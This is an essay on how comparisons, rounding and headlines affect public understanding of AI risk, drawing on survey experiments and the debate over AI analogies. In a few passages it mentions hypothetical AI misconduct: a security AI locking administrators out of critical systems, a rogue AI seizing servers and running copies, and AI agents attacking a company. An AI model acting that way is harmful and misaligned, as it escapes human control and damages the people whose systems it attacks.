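Few people will read a severity scale or a state law on AI, but many will hear AI compared to a bomb, a pandemic or a country of geniuses. Such comparisons can affect comprehension (how well people grasp and remember a quantity) and concern (how much they worry or would give up to prevent the harm). Both are different from accuracy, which is how close people's beliefs are to the truth.

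Someone who hears a data centre's heat compared to that of atomic bombs may correctly remember that the heat is large, worry more, and wrongly expect an explosion. Researchers can measure comprehension and concern with ordinary surveys. It is much harder to measure how accurate people's beliefs are about the harm from an uncontrolled AI system, because nobody knows how much harm it would do.

### Making a large number easier to grasp

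Familiar comparisons help people understand numbers in the news. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) crowdsourced short sentences that restate a number as a ratio, a rank or a different unit. They then tested the sentences in three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 participants. The sentences substantially improved people's ability to recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not read, and notice when a number was wrong.

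One way to write such a sentence is to divide a total by the number of people. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) restates $330 billion as about $1,000 for each person in the United States. The same method turns Apollo Research's $13.3 trillion estimate, for a security AI that locks administrators out of critical systems, into about $39,000 per American. If a newspaper misprinted the estimate as $13.3 billion, the result would be about $39 per American, and a reader might well suspect a mistake, since hospitals and ports slow drastically in the scenario.

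Readers could not tell from the sentence that the estimate rests on a doubtful comparison with hurricanes. A reader who understands the claim and remembers the $39,000 figure may still know no more about the likely damage than someone who has forgotten it. Remembering a country's area is different because surveyors have measured it.

The choice of comparison matters too. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) gives the example that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas, which helps readers who have some idea how big Texas is. Cao and colleagues note that it is hard to identify what makes some comparisons more helpful than others, and that the best one can depend on where the number appears. An atomic bomb seems a poor choice for conveying energy because hardly anyone has a sense of how much energy it releases, even though nearly everyone knows what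 it does to a city.

Rounding can also help readers remember a figure. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which people read news stories with either precise or round numbers. Those who read the round numbers later recalled figures closer to the precise values. A writer who reports an AI loss as "$13.3 trillion" instead of "roughly $10 trillion" may therefore leave readers with a less accurate idea of the figure, besides suggesting more certainty than the estimate deserves.

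*The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, finds that providing numbers can increase comprehension and trust, and can reduce overestimates of risk. It also warns that writers waste their effort if they don't make the numbers easy to use.

### Two thousand birds or 200,000

People who understand that a number is large may still respond weakly to how large it is. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States, where migrating birds were landing and dying. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds the covers would save each year, which was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

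| Birds saved each year | People in the analysis | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per 1,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | $40 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | $3.90 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | $0.44 |

When the number of birds saved was 100 times larger, the average offer rose by only $8, or 10 percent. That increase could easily be chance, because individual answers varied so much that its margin of error is about plus or minus $29. If offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, the last group would have offered an average of $8,000.

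Exxon paid for the research after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The company had an interest in the result, since governments could use surveys like this one to claim damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes that Exxon did not influence the topics or methods, although a preface includes thanks to several people, apparently on Exxon's side, for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research".

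The flat offers also have a more reasonable explanation, which is that people may have judged all three losses to be small. The questionnaires described the deaths as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population. People also have limited money, so their offers can't keep rising in proportion to the number of birds. But those who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds could presumably have afforded more than another $8 for 198,000 more.

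A second experiment, with 1,607 people, suggests that measures of concern depend heavily on how the question is asked. When asked whether they would pay $1,000 to reduce the damage from oil spills, 34 percent of people said yes, but only 3 percent offered $1,000 or more when asked to name their own amount. A survey of how much people fear AI could have the same problem.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found a similar weakening with human lives in a 1997 study led by David Fetherstonhaugh. They asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People wanted about 11 times as many lives saved for the same grant because the group at risk was larger.

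A writer can therefore make the same death toll seem larger or smaller by choosing what to compare it to. A million deaths is 0.0125 percent of humanity, which sounds almost negligible, but it is also more than 300 times the number of people killed in the September 11, 2001 attacks. If people respond to AI disasters as they did to the birds, they might also be about as concerned by 20 million deaths as by 2 billion, even though the difference matters a great deal when choosing between precautions.

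### Headlines and stories

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments on AI headlines, with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about AI catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried them more.

This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. It doesn't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because worrying more is an improvement only for those who weren't worried enough. Headlines that describe a risk may also affect beliefs differently than comparisons with bombs or with people who move as slowly as plants.

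Stories can increase confidence without improving judgement. In experiments on subjects other than AI, Musolff (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than after false quantitative information, even though the beliefs formed after stories were further from what a rational person would conclude. The stories led people to imagine the events in more detail, and they affected even people who said the story had not influenced them. But the lingering effect disappeared when Musolff used more neutral versions of the stories, so emotional tone seems to have mattered more than the format.

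A true story could presumably be just as persuasive, and then the extra confidence would do less harm. But people usually can't tell whether a story about an AI catastrophe will turn out to be true.

### Thirty people and a slow-motion video

Andrew Critch informally tested, on about 30 people, the comparison in which people look as slow as plants to a fast AI system. He showed roughly half of them his slow-motion video of a station platform. He reports that everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison, and that those who saw the video seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong.

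Critch both made the case and judged the response, and he doesn't mention assigning people at random to watch the video. Each group also had only 15 people, so a gap of 30 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be chance. The video may well still be a good way to start a conversation.

A larger trial that measured the same thing would have a more basic problem, because people can think of more disasters without judging correctly how likely they are. Musolff's participants also imagined more while moving further from the rational answer. One critic of the video pointed out that most listeners won't realise on their own that physical processes could hold back a fast AI system. He thought the video would improve people's judgement if it moved them from dismissing the danger to thinking it deserved research, but not if it made them forget those limits. Another critic worried that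 the video would leave people picturing AI as a sped-up human, when an AI system might think in quite different ways.

Researchers could test part of this by asking people how long the earlier 100-day project, with its 20 days of waiting, would take if the thinking became 100 times faster. The correct answer is about 21 days. If people who had just seen the video were more likely to say one day than people who hadn't, the video would have made them less accurate about speed, even if it also made them take AI more seriously. With nearly 400 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who answered correctly.

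### Should people stop using analogies?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, thinks people should mostly stop using analogies for AI risk and argue directly about how AI systems work. In 2024 he collected ten examples from well-known figures, including Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. Barnett believes such analogies often make speakers seem to have a detailed model of AI when they don't.

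Barnett also complains that people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra once repeated a comparison between training an AI system and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that good treatment might not produce a safe animal. But anyone who accepts the choice of animal has largely accepted the conclusion, and the example gives no reason to think that AI will turn out more like a chimpanzee than like a dog.

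Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that nobody can explain anything without analogies. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips makes listeners think of other things that run on chips, and some of what they remember will mislead them. Byrnes sees nothing wrong with physics textbooks comparing electromagnetic fields to shaking strings. He thinks people should ask whether a comparison supports the particular point someone is making, and stop arguing about whether AI is like aliens or like pets overall.

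The two are closer than they sound, since Barnett accepts analogies that explain a concept or convey how someone pictures the future. He also accepts analogies as evidence if people look for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that support their view. Someone citing Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs would also have to count failures like Narváez's expedition.

Hidden analogies may be harder to deal with than open ones. Barnett wrote that he expected AI systems to be shaped by people and born into human society. Thane Ruthenis objected that this made them sound like children, and so made the future sound safe. Barnett had said the passage was meant to be evocative, and he later added a line to say it was not an argument. But Ruthenis has a point that listeners at least know what to challenge when a comparison is open.

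Familiar comparisons can mislead people in a different way. One reply to Barnett argued that comparing future systems to today's chatbots encourages people to assume that current patterns will continue, while comparing AI to aliens conveys how little anyone knows, because nobody knows what aliens would do. Barnett answered that the word "alien" makes people think of Hollywood invaders bent on extermination. Both effects seem plausible, and an experiment could measure them.

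An argument from analogy has a simple structure, which *analogy bank for ai safety* illustrates with cigarettes:

1. Governments regulate cigarettes.
2. AI is sufficiently similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways, because it might also do more harm than good.
3. Therefore, governments should regulate AI.

Nearly all the disagreement concerns the second step. A comparison supports a claim about size only if the two things are alike in whatever determines the amount of harm. Two things can use the same energy or contain the same number of workers and still differ in that respect. Barnett's standard therefore seems right for claims about size, while Byrnes is more convincing about teaching, where a comparison only has to get an idea across.

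Some people take a middle position and recommend using several analogies while stating where each one fails. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, by David Manheim, describes where the comparison with biology fails. Countries have mandatory systems for reporting disease, and laboratories have clear safety standards that largely work when people follow them, but no international law bans developing dangerous AI systems. Manheim accepts the narrow lesson from Covid-19 that people need to act early against something growing exponentially, but he objects to the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

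This approach takes more words, and listeners may remember the comparison but forget the qualification. It is probably still the best option for a speaker who has time to explain, but one with only ten seconds might do better to leave the comparison out.

### Rewriting a misleading claim

An invented headline reads, "A rogue AI on a thousand stolen servers would be an army of 126,656 tireless hackers, as devastating as a nuclear bomb." The figure of 126,656 is the unrounded result of the earlier calculation for an escaped system with 8,000 H100 chips. The table shows what needs to change in the headline.

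| Original words | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "would be" | "might", with the conditions stated | The system would first have to take over the servers and keep them |
| "an army" | An amount of work | An army has weapons and a commander, while copies of a model have only the access they obtain |
| "126,656" | About 200,000 people's work, with a range | The original number counts copies, and its six digits suggest a precision that the calculation lacks |
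| "tireless" | Removed | The estimate of work already assumes that the copies run all day |
| "hackers" | People doing software tasks | The estimate comes from software tests, and few of those tasks involve breaking into anything |
| "as devastating as a nuclear bomb" | Two break-ins or attacks with known results | Nothing in the calculation leads from a number of copies to an amount of destruction |

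The same high and low assumptions used in the estimate for OpenAI's chips give a range equivalent to the work of about 15,000 to 5 million people. To make 200,000 easier to picture, the new version compares it with the world's cybersecurity workforce, which the industry body ISC2 put at 5.5 million in 2024. That group is more relevant than the population of a city because cybersecurity workers would be trying to stop the attack.

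The rewritten claim reads:

> If an AI system took over a thousand powerful AI servers and kept them without anyone noticing, it might do as much software work as about 200,000 people, though the true figure could be anywhere from 15,000 to 5 million. Two hundred thousand people is roughly 4 percent of the world's cybersecurity workforce. In 2025, UK government testers thought AI models were unlikely to manage this kind of takeover, though newer models may be more capable. The harm would depend on what the system broke into. About 700 AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 and did little damage as far as is known, while NotPetya, a worm that people released in 2017, cost more than $10 billion.

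This version gives no probability because nobody has a reliable one. It is also far too long for a headline. An editor with room for one sentence could write, "An AI that hijacked a thousand servers might do the work of 200,000 people, but the damage would depend on what it could reach."
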